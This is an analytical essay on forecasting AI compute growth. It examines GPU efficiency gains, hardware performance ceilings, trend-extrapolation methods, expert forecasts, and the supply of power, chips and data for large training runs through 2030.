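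These factors are rounded estimates and are not quite consistent. Dally also reports that operations per joule rose 1,250-fold, so the B200 must draw about four times as much power as the K20X, but his list has no factor for power. The factors for formats, instructions, transistors and sparsity should all raise efficiency, and their product is 2,400, nearly twice the efficiency gain he reports.

The total also mixes different kinds of operation, because the K20X figure counts 32-bit operations while the B200 figure counts 4-bit ones, including operations the chip skips. For 32-bit arithmetic alone, Nvidia lists its 2026 Rubin GPU at 130 trillion operations per second, which is 33 times the K20X's rate, or growth of about 28% a year.

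### Which gains run out

With all of Dally's factors combined, chip performance roughly doubled every year for 12 years. Smaller transistors and extra silicon alone would have given a sixfold gain over that period, or 16% a year. A forecaster who extends the whole trend therefore assumes that engineers will keep finding new sources of improvement as large as the ones they have used up.

Complex instructions are the clearest example of a source of efficiency gains that has run out. Dally estimates that instruction overhead in current GPUs is about 11% of the energy used for arithmetic. Removing all of it would make the arithmetic only 1.11 times as efficient, compared with the 12.5-fold gain from complex instructions so far.

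Shortening numbers further can bring only limited gains. Going from 4 bits to 1 would save a factor of 4 in moving numbers and at most about 16 in multiplying them, and models need some precision. Nvidia made its 4-bit format, NVFP4, accurate enough by giving every group of 16 numbers its own scale factor, which raises the average storage to 4.5 bits per number. Nvidia also clips extreme values. Suppose a layer's weights run from −0.8 to 0.8 but most lie within 0.2 of zero. Clipping everything beyond ±0.2 to ±0.2 puts the format's 16 possible values four times closer together where most of the weights are. Dally says clipping makes four bits almost as accurate as six.

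He does not consider one bit the lower limit, because compression can store a symbol in less than one bit on average. For example, if 95% of the entries in a list are 0 and the rest are 1, an ideal code needs about 0.29 bits per entry. This reduces the memory and bandwidth needed to store and move numbers, but the chip still has to decode them before it multiplies.

According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), there is "little or no room" for number formats to shrink further. Dally is more optimistic, although he agrees that the easy gains are gone. As Nvidia's chief scientist, he knows of unannounced designs but also has a commercial interest in optimism. Even if he is right, shorter formats can hardly repeat the 32-fold gain. In 2024 he expected that better sparsity, number formats and data movement would together improve efficiency about another tenfold, but he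 gave no date. Spread over ten years, that would be 26% a year.

Manufacturers can keep adding silicon and power for as long as buyers will pay for them. The B200 joins two pieces of silicon, called dies, each as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Rubin also has two. 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts Rubin's power at roughly 1.8 kilowatts, 0.4 kilowatts more than its predecessor's, and reports that Nvidia plans a 2027 version with four dies and twice the 4-bit performance. On those figures, 4-bit performance per die would not improve.

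### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff, in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), asked how much further specialised chips could improve once transistors stopped shrinking. They divided each chip's gain into two parts:

specialisation return = total gain / gain expected from the transistors

To calculate the expected gain, they collected datasheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. From these they fitted formulas for how many transistors fit on a chip of a given size and how many a given power budget can keep active. Without a power limit, an 800 mm² chip with 5-nanometre transistors would have about 1,000 times the throughput of a small 45-nanometre chip. At 800 watts, it would have only about 300 times the throughput. Esmaeilzadeh's group called this effect dark silicon.

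Bitcoin mining is a simple example because every chip computes the same fixed function. Between 2012 and 2016, specialised mining chips improved 510-fold in performance per unit of area. Transistors accounted for a factor of 307, and better design for the remaining factor of about 1.7. On GPUs, video game frame rates rose 13- to 16-fold from the 65-nanometre generation to the 16-nanometre one, but better design contributed a factor of between 1.0 and 1.6.

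By contrast, the image-recognition neural network AlexNet ran up to 24 times faster within a few years on FPGAs, which are chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture. The specialisation return rose as much as sixfold. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed these gains to the field being young and expected the return to level off as designs matured.

To estimate the ceilings, they assumed that the 5-nanometre generation would be the last and calculated the physical potential of the best chip it allowed. They then extrapolated from the best existing chips in two ways. The optimistic projection assumes that performance rises linearly with physical potential, and the pessimistic one that it rises only logarithmically.

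| Application | Past gain in performance | Further gain in performance | Further gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoding (custom chips) | 64 | 3–130 | 1.2–14 |
| Game graphics (GPUs) | 16 | 1.4–2.5 | 1.4–1.7 |
| Image recognition (FPGAs) | 22.5 | 2.1–3.4 | 2.7–3.5 |
| Bitcoin mining (custom chips) | 600 | 2–20 | 1.4–5 |

The range for video decoding is too wide to be very useful as a forecast. The range for GPUs is narrower, but manufacturers have since exceeded the limits it assumed. Fuchs and Wentzlaff assumed that a GPU would have one die of at most 815 mm² and draw at most 345 watts. Rubin has two dies and draws about five times that power. According to Hashrate Index, TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometre process, one generation beyond the one the study assumed would be the last.

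Their larger omission was GPUs running neural networks, where specialisation gave much larger gains. The B200 has about 208 billion transistors, roughly 30 times the K20X's 7 billion. Dividing Dally's 5,000-fold gain by 30 leaves a gain of about 170-fold from specialisation, or somewhat less after allowing for faster clocks. That is still about a hundred times the gain from specialisation in graphics. Part of the difference comes from how performance is measured, since a game must produce the same picture on every chip, while Dally's count treats a 4-bit operation as equal to a 32-bit one.

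The argument in "The Accelerator Wall" has held up better than its numbers. The paper found that moving to a new type of chip brings a large gain once, after which most progress comes from better transistors. Tensor cores fit this pattern because they removed nearly all of the instruction overhead, leaving little for later designs to remove.

Later work suggests that transistors now add less than the study assumed and design more. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, estimates how much a language model gains when a chip of fixed size moves from 12-nanometre to 3-nanometre transistors. It extends Amdahl's law to three kinds of work. Arithmetic takes 64% of the running time and becomes 14.5 times faster. Waiting for memory bandwidth takes 26% and does not improve. The remaining 10% depends on delays within the chip and becomes about 2.6 times faster. The speedup is therefore

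1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9

The article also presents a design called Galileo, which outperforms the A100 and H100 on AI tasks in simulation despite using older 12-nanometre transistors. If a real chip performed as well, that would mean GPU designers had not used all the gains available from specialisation. But simulated designs often lose some of their advantage when engineers build them.

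### A forecast for GPUs

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu forecast that GPUs would stop improving between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 32-bit arithmetic. They excluded tensor cores. They fitted a performance formula to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021:

log₁₀(FLOP per second) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size in nm)

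Under this formula, doubling the number of cores makes a chip 1.89 times as fast, and halving the process size makes it 1.32 times as fast. The two variables explain 95% of the variation in the data. For the H100, which was released after the period the data cover, the formula predicts 4.7 × 10¹³ FLOP per second from its 16,896 cores and 5-nanometre process. The actual figure is 6.7 × 10¹³, so the prediction is about 30% too low.

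Hobbhahn and Besiroglu then extended the trends in process size and number of cores. Among all GPUs, the number of cores doubled every 2.7 years and process size halved every 4.8 years. Because they were forecasting the best GPUs, they used trend lines near the edge of the data. For process size, they used the smallest 5%, and for the number of cores, they drew at random from four lines between the 80th and 95th percentiles.

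They then set a lower limit on transistor size. Published estimates ranged from about 0.5 nanometres, the spacing of silicon's crystal structure, to 3 nanometres for the length of a transistor's gate. A laboratory had made a transistor with a fin about 0.6 nanometres wide. They represented the uncertainty with a log-normal distribution shifted by 0.5 nanometres. Its median is 1.5 nanometres, with 97% of the probability below 3 nanometres and almost none below 0.7.

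In the model, once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors for each. The historical minimum was 600,000 transistors per core, and the minimum among GPUs used for AI was about 2.4 million. The model's limit has a median of about 1.35 million.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu drew values from these distributions 1,000 times and calculated a path for each draw. Every path bends when transistors reach their minimum size and flattens when cores also reach theirs. The median years for these two points are 2030 and 2033.

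They also forecast 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, assuming that buyers use a chip for three years. This appears to be a mistake, because that is about the total FLOP a chip running at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs in three years, before dividing by its price. For a $10,000 chip, the result is 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar.

The model's most doubtful step is its use of process size. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu acknowledged that it "seems to be a made-up term", but they kept it because it had closely followed real transistor dimensions. If nominal process sizes keep shrinking faster than the transistors themselves, the model will reach its atomic limit while real transistors are still many atoms wide.

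### Rubin and the 2022 forecast

Nvidia's specifications make it possible to compare Rubin with the forecast in several number formats. The H100 figures below exclude sparsity.

| Format | H100, 2022 (FLOP per second) | Rubin, 2026 (FLOP per second) | Rubin relative to 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, as in the forecast | 6.7 × 10¹³ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.13 |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 4 |
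| 8-bit, tensor cores | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ | 17.5 |
| 4-bit, training | not supported | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ | 35 |
| 4-bit, inference | not supported | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 50 |

Rubin has just entered the forecast range for 32-bit arithmetic. Its rate for 32-bit matrix multiplication, which Wccftech lists as 4 × 10¹⁴, is also within the range. The forecast will be wrong if chips exceed 10¹⁵ on its measure or keep improving well after 2035. If the best GPUs keep doubling in performance every 2.7 years, as they have in the past, Rubin's successors will reach 10¹⁵ around 2034. The results so far fit the forecast, but they are only a weak test of it.

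Growth since the H100 has been slower than that, at about 18% a year, and almost all of it came from adding a second die. Each of Rubin's two dies performs about 6.5 × 10¹³ 32-bit operations per second, slightly fewer than the H100's single die, so performance per die has been flat for four years on the forecast's measure.

This resulted from how Nvidia used its transistors, not from atomic limits. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on one die, and Rubin has 336 billion on two, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). The number per die has doubled, but Nvidia has used the additional transistors for purposes other than 32-bit arithmetic, including faster low-precision arithmetic. The model predicts that designers will get more 32-bit arithmetic from each transistor as the limits approach, but a trillion 32-bit operations per second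 took 1.2 billion transistors on the H100 and takes 2.6 billion on Rubin.

The forecast uses the wrong measure of performance for AI. The H100 had already reached the top of its range, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, in 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores in 2022, the year the forecast came out. Rubin reaches 35 times that figure in 4-bit training. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu stated clearly what they had excluded, so their calculation is not in error, but anyone who took the figure as a ceiling on AI chips would have been wrong from the start.

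### Growth rates in 2026

Estimates of how fast chips are improving depend heavily on the measure.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw operations per second | about 20% | 3.8 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 36% | 2.3 |
| AI performance per chip, since 2015 | 60% | 1.5 |
| Operations per joule | 29–40% | 2.0–2.7 |
| Performance per dollar, since the early 2010s | 32% | 2.5 |
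| Performance per dollar, since 2023 | 49% | 1.7 |

The 20% figure comes from Epoch AI's introduction to its hardware database, which attributes faster gains to tensor cores and shorter number formats. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found 36% a year for 16-bit arithmetic and a similar trend for 32-bit. The 28% a year from the K20X to Rubin is about halfway between these two estimates for ordinary arithmetic.

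Epoch AI's overview reports that energy efficiency grows roughly 40% a year and doubles about every 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, because efficiency growing 40% a year would double in about two years. Doubling every 2.7 years requires growth of only about 29% a year. The overview's example supports the slower rate, since it puts the B200 (2024) at about three times the computation per watt of the A100 (2020), or growth of about 32% a year.

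Performance per dollar has recently grown faster than its long-term trend. To compare chips with different number formats, Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a 4-bit operation counts a quarter as much as a 16-bit one. This removes much of the gain from using shorter numbers, but growth since 2023 still averages 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). That growth was uneven. It was only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200. Three years of data that include only one such switch are a weak basis for a long forecast.

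Rubin is faster than the H100 partly because it uses more power. In 8-bit arithmetic it is 8.8 times as fast, but it draws about 2.6 times the power. Performance per watt therefore rose 3.4-fold in four years, or 36% a year, which is close to the older trend.

Prices could also fall without any technical progress. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. This is partly because Google pays close to the cost of production for its own chips, while Nvidia's customers also pay its profit margin. Competition could reduce that margin, but prices would stop falling for this reason once they approached cost.

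A chip's peak arithmetic speed can also be a poor guide to how fast it runs a model. To generate each token, the chip must read the weights it needs from memory. When it serves a single user, it uses each one only once per token, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. Rubin performs up to five times as many 4-bit operations per second as Blackwell, but its memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second is only 2.4 times the B200's.

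In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to its *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, as measured by this index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Chips can therefore become much more useful for running models even when their peak arithmetic speed improves slowly.

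## Fitted curves and expert forecasts

Epoch AI's 2022 forecast for GPUs based its ceiling on the size of atoms. Forecasters who know of no such physical limit can fit an S-shaped curve to past growth and estimate the ceiling from that curve. Others extend the trend without a ceiling, or ask experts when they expect growth to end.

Fitting a curve to estimate a ceiling provides very little information until the quantity is about halfway there, and the estimate tends to be too low. Extending the trend works reasonably well for many technologies, and researchers have measured how quickly its errors grow, but the method cannot predict a break such as a plateau. Expert judgement has a mixed record on AI. A well-known 2020 model was close on training compute but predicted much slower algorithmic progress than researchers later measured. In two forecasting contests, participants expected far less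 progress than occurred.

### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

The standard growth curves in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, include an upper limit L among their constants. On the most common one, the logistic curve, a quantity x grows at the rate

k(1 − x/L)

where k is the growth rate far below the ceiling. Suppose two quantities have the same k, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000.

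| Level x | Growth rate if the ceiling is 100 | Growth rate if the ceiling is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990k | 0.999k |
| 10 | 0.90k | 0.99k |
| 50 | 0.50k | 0.95k |
| 90 | 0.10k | 0.91k |

If both start at 1, the second quantity is at 10.9 when the first reaches 10. Measurements that scatter by 10% would hide this difference, although the ceilings differ tenfold. The forecaster also has to estimate k from the same data, and a slightly lower k brings the high-ceiling curve even closer to the other one. The difference becomes obvious only later, for example when the first quantity is at 50 and the second is at 90.

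Warning of a plateau comes very late for a fast-growing quantity. On a logistic curve with initial exponential growth rate k, going from 10% to 50% of the ceiling takes ln(9)/k years. For training compute, which has grown about 4.5-fold a year, that is about a year and a half, enough time for only a few of the largest training runs. For AI chip performance per dollar, which has grown 32% a year over the long run, it is about eight years.

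*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, by Theodore Modis and Alain Debecker, estimated the error in fitted S-curves from some 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the estimated ceiling will be less than 20% with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives the same rule but puts the confidence at 95%. The rule is hard to apply to a forecast, because a forecaster needs to know the ceiling to tell whether the data cover half of the curve. It also assumes that growth is logistic.

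Fitted curves also tend to set the ceiling too low. Modis, who estimated that he had fitted 15,000 to 20,000 S-curves to historical data, found this tendency in every fitting program, and found that noisier data make it worse. He compensated by running several fits with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest plausible ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, which was within the error he expected.

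Modis's Microsoft example shows how much a forecast depends on the quantity chosen. An S-curve fitted to the company's quarterly revenue predicts that revenue will level off at a ceiling. One fitted to cumulative revenue predicts that the total will level off, which means quarterly revenue must peak and then fall towards zero. In 2007 Modis preferred the second forecast and thought Microsoft's market might be half full. A logistic curve grows fastest at its halfway point, so revenue should have peaked at about that time. But it rose from $51 billion in the 2007 financial year to $282 billion in 2025, or about 3.5-fold after inflation. Modis had made an exception for a major change in the company, and its move into cloud computing may qualify, but such a broad exception makes the forecast very hard to prove wrong.

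### S-curves and real technologies

Clayton Christensen compared S-curves with the history of disk drives in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992). Individual components improved along S-shaped paths, but the curve for an established component flattened at a much higher level of performance in some companies than in others. Christensen suggested that a forecast that a technology is mature may itself stall progress, because a company that believes the forecast stops investing. Henderson's account of optical lithography describes a similar link between beliefs about a limit and investment. One company's flat curve is therefore poor evidence that the whole technology has reached a ceiling.

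In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis followed 14 technologies in four markets and found that performance stayed flat for long periods and then improved sharply, rather than following a single S-curve.

In a larger study, *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) tested whether S-curves could predict technological performance. They collected the best performance on sale each year for 25 technologies, including lamps, monitors, printers, batteries and computer storage. They set aside the last five years of each record, fitted several models to the rest, and compared the forecasts with the data they had set aside. They measured errors on a logarithmic scale, and the last column below gives them as factors.

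| Model | Median error (logarithmic) | Typical forecast wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| Gompertz (an S-curve with a different shape) | 0.31 | 1.36 |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| No change from the last observed value | 0.24 | 1.27 |
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 1.22 |

The logistic curve did better than exponential growth but slightly worse than assuming that nothing would change for five years. Step And Wait, the researchers' own model, did best. It predicts the size of the next improvement and the wait before it. Its win is somewhat less impressive because the researchers designed both the model and the test, but the logistic curve's poor result does not depend on Step And Wait.

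A forecast of "no change" does well because many technologies go years without an improvement. Sood and colleagues' model predicts an average wait for an improvement of 1.9 years for fibre optics, 5.2 years for laser printers and almost 20 years for incandescent lamps. Over 20 years, a "no change" forecast would fail badly for any technology still improving. An analyst therefore needs to see a flat stretch much longer than a technology's usual wait to show that it has reached a plateau.

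Some errors were also far larger than the median. Even when Sood and colleagues added information such as the number of competing technologies, every model's forecast for LED lamps was wrong by an average factor of three or more. The five-year test windows also mostly cover the same period, 2005 to 2009, so an event that affected many markets at once could have distorted the comparison.

### Forecasts without a ceiling

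Trend extrapolation does not require a ceiling. Its users instead have to decide what drives the trend. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data on cost and production. The three simplest were:

- Moore's law, in a general form, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each year.
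- Wright's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.
- Goddard's law, under which cost depends on annual production, so that savings come only from scale.

The other three were a version of Wright's law with a one-year delay and two combinations of the simple laws.

Nagy and colleagues tested the formulas by hindcasting, which means forecasting past years using only earlier data. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was close behind. A combination of the two, proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison. The extra variable had probably led the formula to fit noise.

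For all the remaining formulas, errors were large from the start and grew with time, with the square root of the logarithmic error rising by about 0.025 for each additional year. Uncertainty also grows with time in Nagy and colleagues' forecast for home solar electricity. They expected a price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

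Moore's and Wright's laws gave similar forecasts because production usually grew exponentially. If cumulative production doubles at regular intervals, a cost that falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling also falls by a fixed percentage each year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that Wright's law was only slightly better in later hindcasts, and that the two laws usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount. Averaging their forecasts therefore does little to reduce error.

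The two laws make different predictions for what happens when production stops growing. Suppose cumulative production has been doubling every three years and annual output then stays constant. The next doubling takes 4.3 years, the one after it 8.7 and the third 17. Under Wright's law, cost reductions slow in the same proportion, even if the technology is nowhere near a physical limit, while under Moore's law they continue at the same rate. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of slowing production to tell which law is right. This matters for AI because spending on chips has grown quickly, and a plateau in spending could also slow improvement in the chips themselves.

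None of the six formulas contains a ceiling, so the comparison does not show whether an S-curve would have done better or worse.

### Progress as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned Moore's law into a method that also predicts its own errors. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

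Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. A shock permanently shifts the path, so the forecast starts from the latest cost instead of from a trend line through all the data. The forecaster estimates μ and K from the last m yearly changes and extends the drift for τ years. The expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is

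(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the second bracket comes from new shocks, which accumulate each year. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats every year. If the drift is estimated from five yearly changes, its error contributes more than the new shocks after five years. The first factor allows for the difficulty of estimating K from little data.

Farmer and Lafond hindcast 53 technologies with m = 5, which gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks are not independent and a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. With this persistence added, the model matched the errors at nearly all horizons, but partly because Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of the persistence (0.63, where 0 means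 none) to produce the match. Direct estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25.

The cost of a transistor, for example, fell about 39% a year (μ = −0.50, K = 0.24). From 20 yearly changes, the model with persistence predicts a roughly 150-fold fall over the next ten years. One standard deviation is a factor of about 3.5, so the range runs from about 40-fold to 500-fold. An error of that size moves the date at which the cost reaches a given level by only about 2.5 years. Across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also had larger shocks, so fast improvement does not make a trend more reliable.

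The trends were surprisingly stable. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used longer histories, up to the 16 years they tested in detail, which would not happen if old data were misleading. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than predicted, but fewer technologies had long enough records to test this.

The results look better than a plateau forecaster should expect, for two reasons. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies would be dropped, so the hindcasts probably understate the risk that progress stops. The sample also has little to do with computers. Of the 53 remaining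 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals and only four are electronic hardware.

More fundamentally, the model cannot predict a break in the trend. Some of the technologies did have breaks, which are included in the measured errors, but the model treats them as random variation. It would have extended the growth in processor clock rates through 2004, because nothing in the earlier rates showed that power would soon limit them. Analysts usually confirm a break afterwards, as Epoch AI did when it tested AI capability scores for an acceleration. To predict one, they need information from outside the series, such as a power budget or the cost of the next factory.

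### Cotra's ceilings

Experts can supply such information, but their judgement can also be unreliable. Farmer and Lafond cite American forecasts that underestimated the cost of nuclear power by about a factor of three for several decades.

In AI, the best-known forecast with explicit ceilings is *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. TAI, or transformative AI, means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train such a system from biological quantities, including the computation a human brain performs over a childhood and the computation in all of evolution. She then combined three trends, each with a ceiling, to project when a developer could afford that much compute.

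| Quantity | Assumed growth | Assumed ceiling | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | Roughly a millionfold gain this century | Doubled every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, and every 1.7 years since 2023 |
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every 2 years | 1% of US economic output | See below |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Doubles every 2 to 3 years | Differs between the biological comparisons | Doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023 |

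The first two trends together give a forecast for training compute. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and would buy four times as much in 2025, so a $1 billion run that year would use about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ by early 2026, so the forecast was right to within a small factor. GPT-3, the largest language model when she wrote, had used about a thousandth of the forecast amount.

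Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress looks much too low. Over five years, efficiency grows fourfold if it doubles every 2.5 years, as she assumed, and about 180-fold if it doubles every eight months. The two rates measure slightly different things. The faster one tracks how quickly the compute needed to match an existing language model falls, while Cotra needed the rate for a much more capable future system. But this difference can't easily explain such a large gap.

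Cotra's ceilings remain untested. On her schedule, spending would not reach one percent of US output, now about $300 billion, until the early 2040s. So far the forecast has depended only on the growth rates. In 2022 she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040.

### Surveys and forecasting contests

Surveys collect more opinions, but their questions are often too vague for the answers to be scored. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, which includes a survey with 475 responses. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

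The survey question did not name a quantity, a ceiling or a date, so the result is not a forecast that scaling will plateau, though news reports and commentators can easily read it as one. A respondent could expect pretraining loss to fall for another decade and still doubt that this would lead to general intelligence. The phrase "current approaches" is also ambiguous, because it may or may not cover new training methods applied to the same kind of model, and developers keep introducing such methods. The result does show that most of the researchers who answered did not expect more compute alone to produce general intelligence. However, most respondents worked at universities, so they were less likely to have seen the results of the largest training runs.

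Forecasting contests ask for probabilities and dates, which can be checked against what happens. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI test scores from professional forecasters. As he reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), they expected the best model to solve 12.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, by June 2022, but the best model solved 50.3%.

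The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It included 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier contests, and 80 experts on the risks in question. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

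These forecasts all underestimated AI, but there are few of them, and both examples concern mathematics. They also concern test scores, which can jump when developers change their methods, as happened in both cases. Forecasters may do better on training compute, which depends on chip orders and construction plans that companies announce years ahead. Asking forecasters whether any training run will exceed 10²⁸ FLOP before 2030 would test a claimed ceiling directly, and they would have to consider the supply of power, chips, data and money.

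## Counting the inputs to large training runs

A large training run needs power, chips, data, time and money. Supply accounting estimates the largest run that each of these inputs will allow by a given year, then takes the smallest estimate as the limit. The method suits AI because companies announce chip factories, power stations and data centres years before they open.

In 2024 Epoch AI used this method to estimate that a developer could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. It expected power to be the tightest constraint, followed by chip production. So far supply has grown about as fast as Epoch AI assumed, or faster. Funding limits, which the study mostly left out, will probably slow the growth of training compute around the end of the decade, unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

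Unlike the limit studies of Wall and others, supply accounting estimates what companies will probably build, so a developer that spends more than expected can exceed the estimate even if the accounting was sound.

### Power and chips in 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) covers four inputs. The ranges below are 80% intervals. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

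| Input | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (unavoidable delays) | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Including its share of cooling, networks and other equipment, each H100 needs about 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts for the whole cluster. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.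 US data centres had a total capacity of roughly 40 gigawatts at the time.

To estimate how much power one developer could get, Epoch AI assumed that American data centre capacity would grow 15% a year, to about 90 gigawatts in 2030. Ordinary internet and cloud services would need 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts. This estimate is very sensitive to the growth rate, because AI gets only the power that other uses leave over. Growth of 10% a year would leave about 12 gigawatts for AI, while 20% would leave about 60.

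A developer can avoid the limits of a local grid by training at several sites, as Google did with Gemini Ultra. The sites have to exchange updates after every batch, the group of tokens that a model processes before it adjusts its parameters. Epoch AI considered a fibre loop of 11,000 kilometres joining the main American data centre regions. Each exchange would take 110 milliseconds, which allows about 240 million updates in 300 days. With 60 million tokens per batch, that would allow a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, so distance is not much of an obstacle. The capacity of the links between sites is a tighter limit, which would allow 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

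Developers can also build their own power stations. An H100 cost about $17,000 per kilowatt of power needed, while a gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with carbon capture. Epoch AI calculated that paying for the plants and fuel would have added about 20% to a developer's hardware costs in 2024 and would add about 40% by 2030. A developer who can afford the chips can therefore afford the electricity, but may not get it in time. Builders can finish gas and solar plants in under two years, but connecting a new plant to the grid in the United States takes about five years on average. Transmission lines take about ten years, and transformers up to two. Because of these delays, Epoch AI assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts expected.

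A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would occupy almost 20 million H100-equivalents for six months. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million. In 2024 the bottlenecks in chip production were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. Silicon was not scarce, since making two million H100s would have used only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chips. Epoch AI expected AI chip output to grow 30% to 100% a year, which gave a central estimate of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP for the largest run. If TSMC used all its most advanced capacity for AI chips, the estimate would rise to between 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

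The overall figure of 2 × 10²⁹ is lower than the central estimate for chips because a run needs enough of every input at once. If two independent inputs each have a 50% chance of allowing a run of a certain size, the chance that both allow it is 25%. Epoch AI's model reduced this effect by assuming that power and chip supply tend to grow together, since large investments in one usually come with large investments in the other.

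The largest runs in 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and fourfold annual growth would bring them to the same figure, 2 × 10²⁹, by 2030. Epoch AI therefore forecast that these inputs would let the trend continue until 2030, and did not predict that it would stop then.

### The stock of human text

Larger models need more text. Under the Chinchilla rule, which comes from scaling experiments, a model makes the best use of its training compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. Since training compute is about six times parameters times tokens, a data set of D tokens is enough for a run of

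6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D² FLOP

Doubling the data therefore allows a run four times as large.

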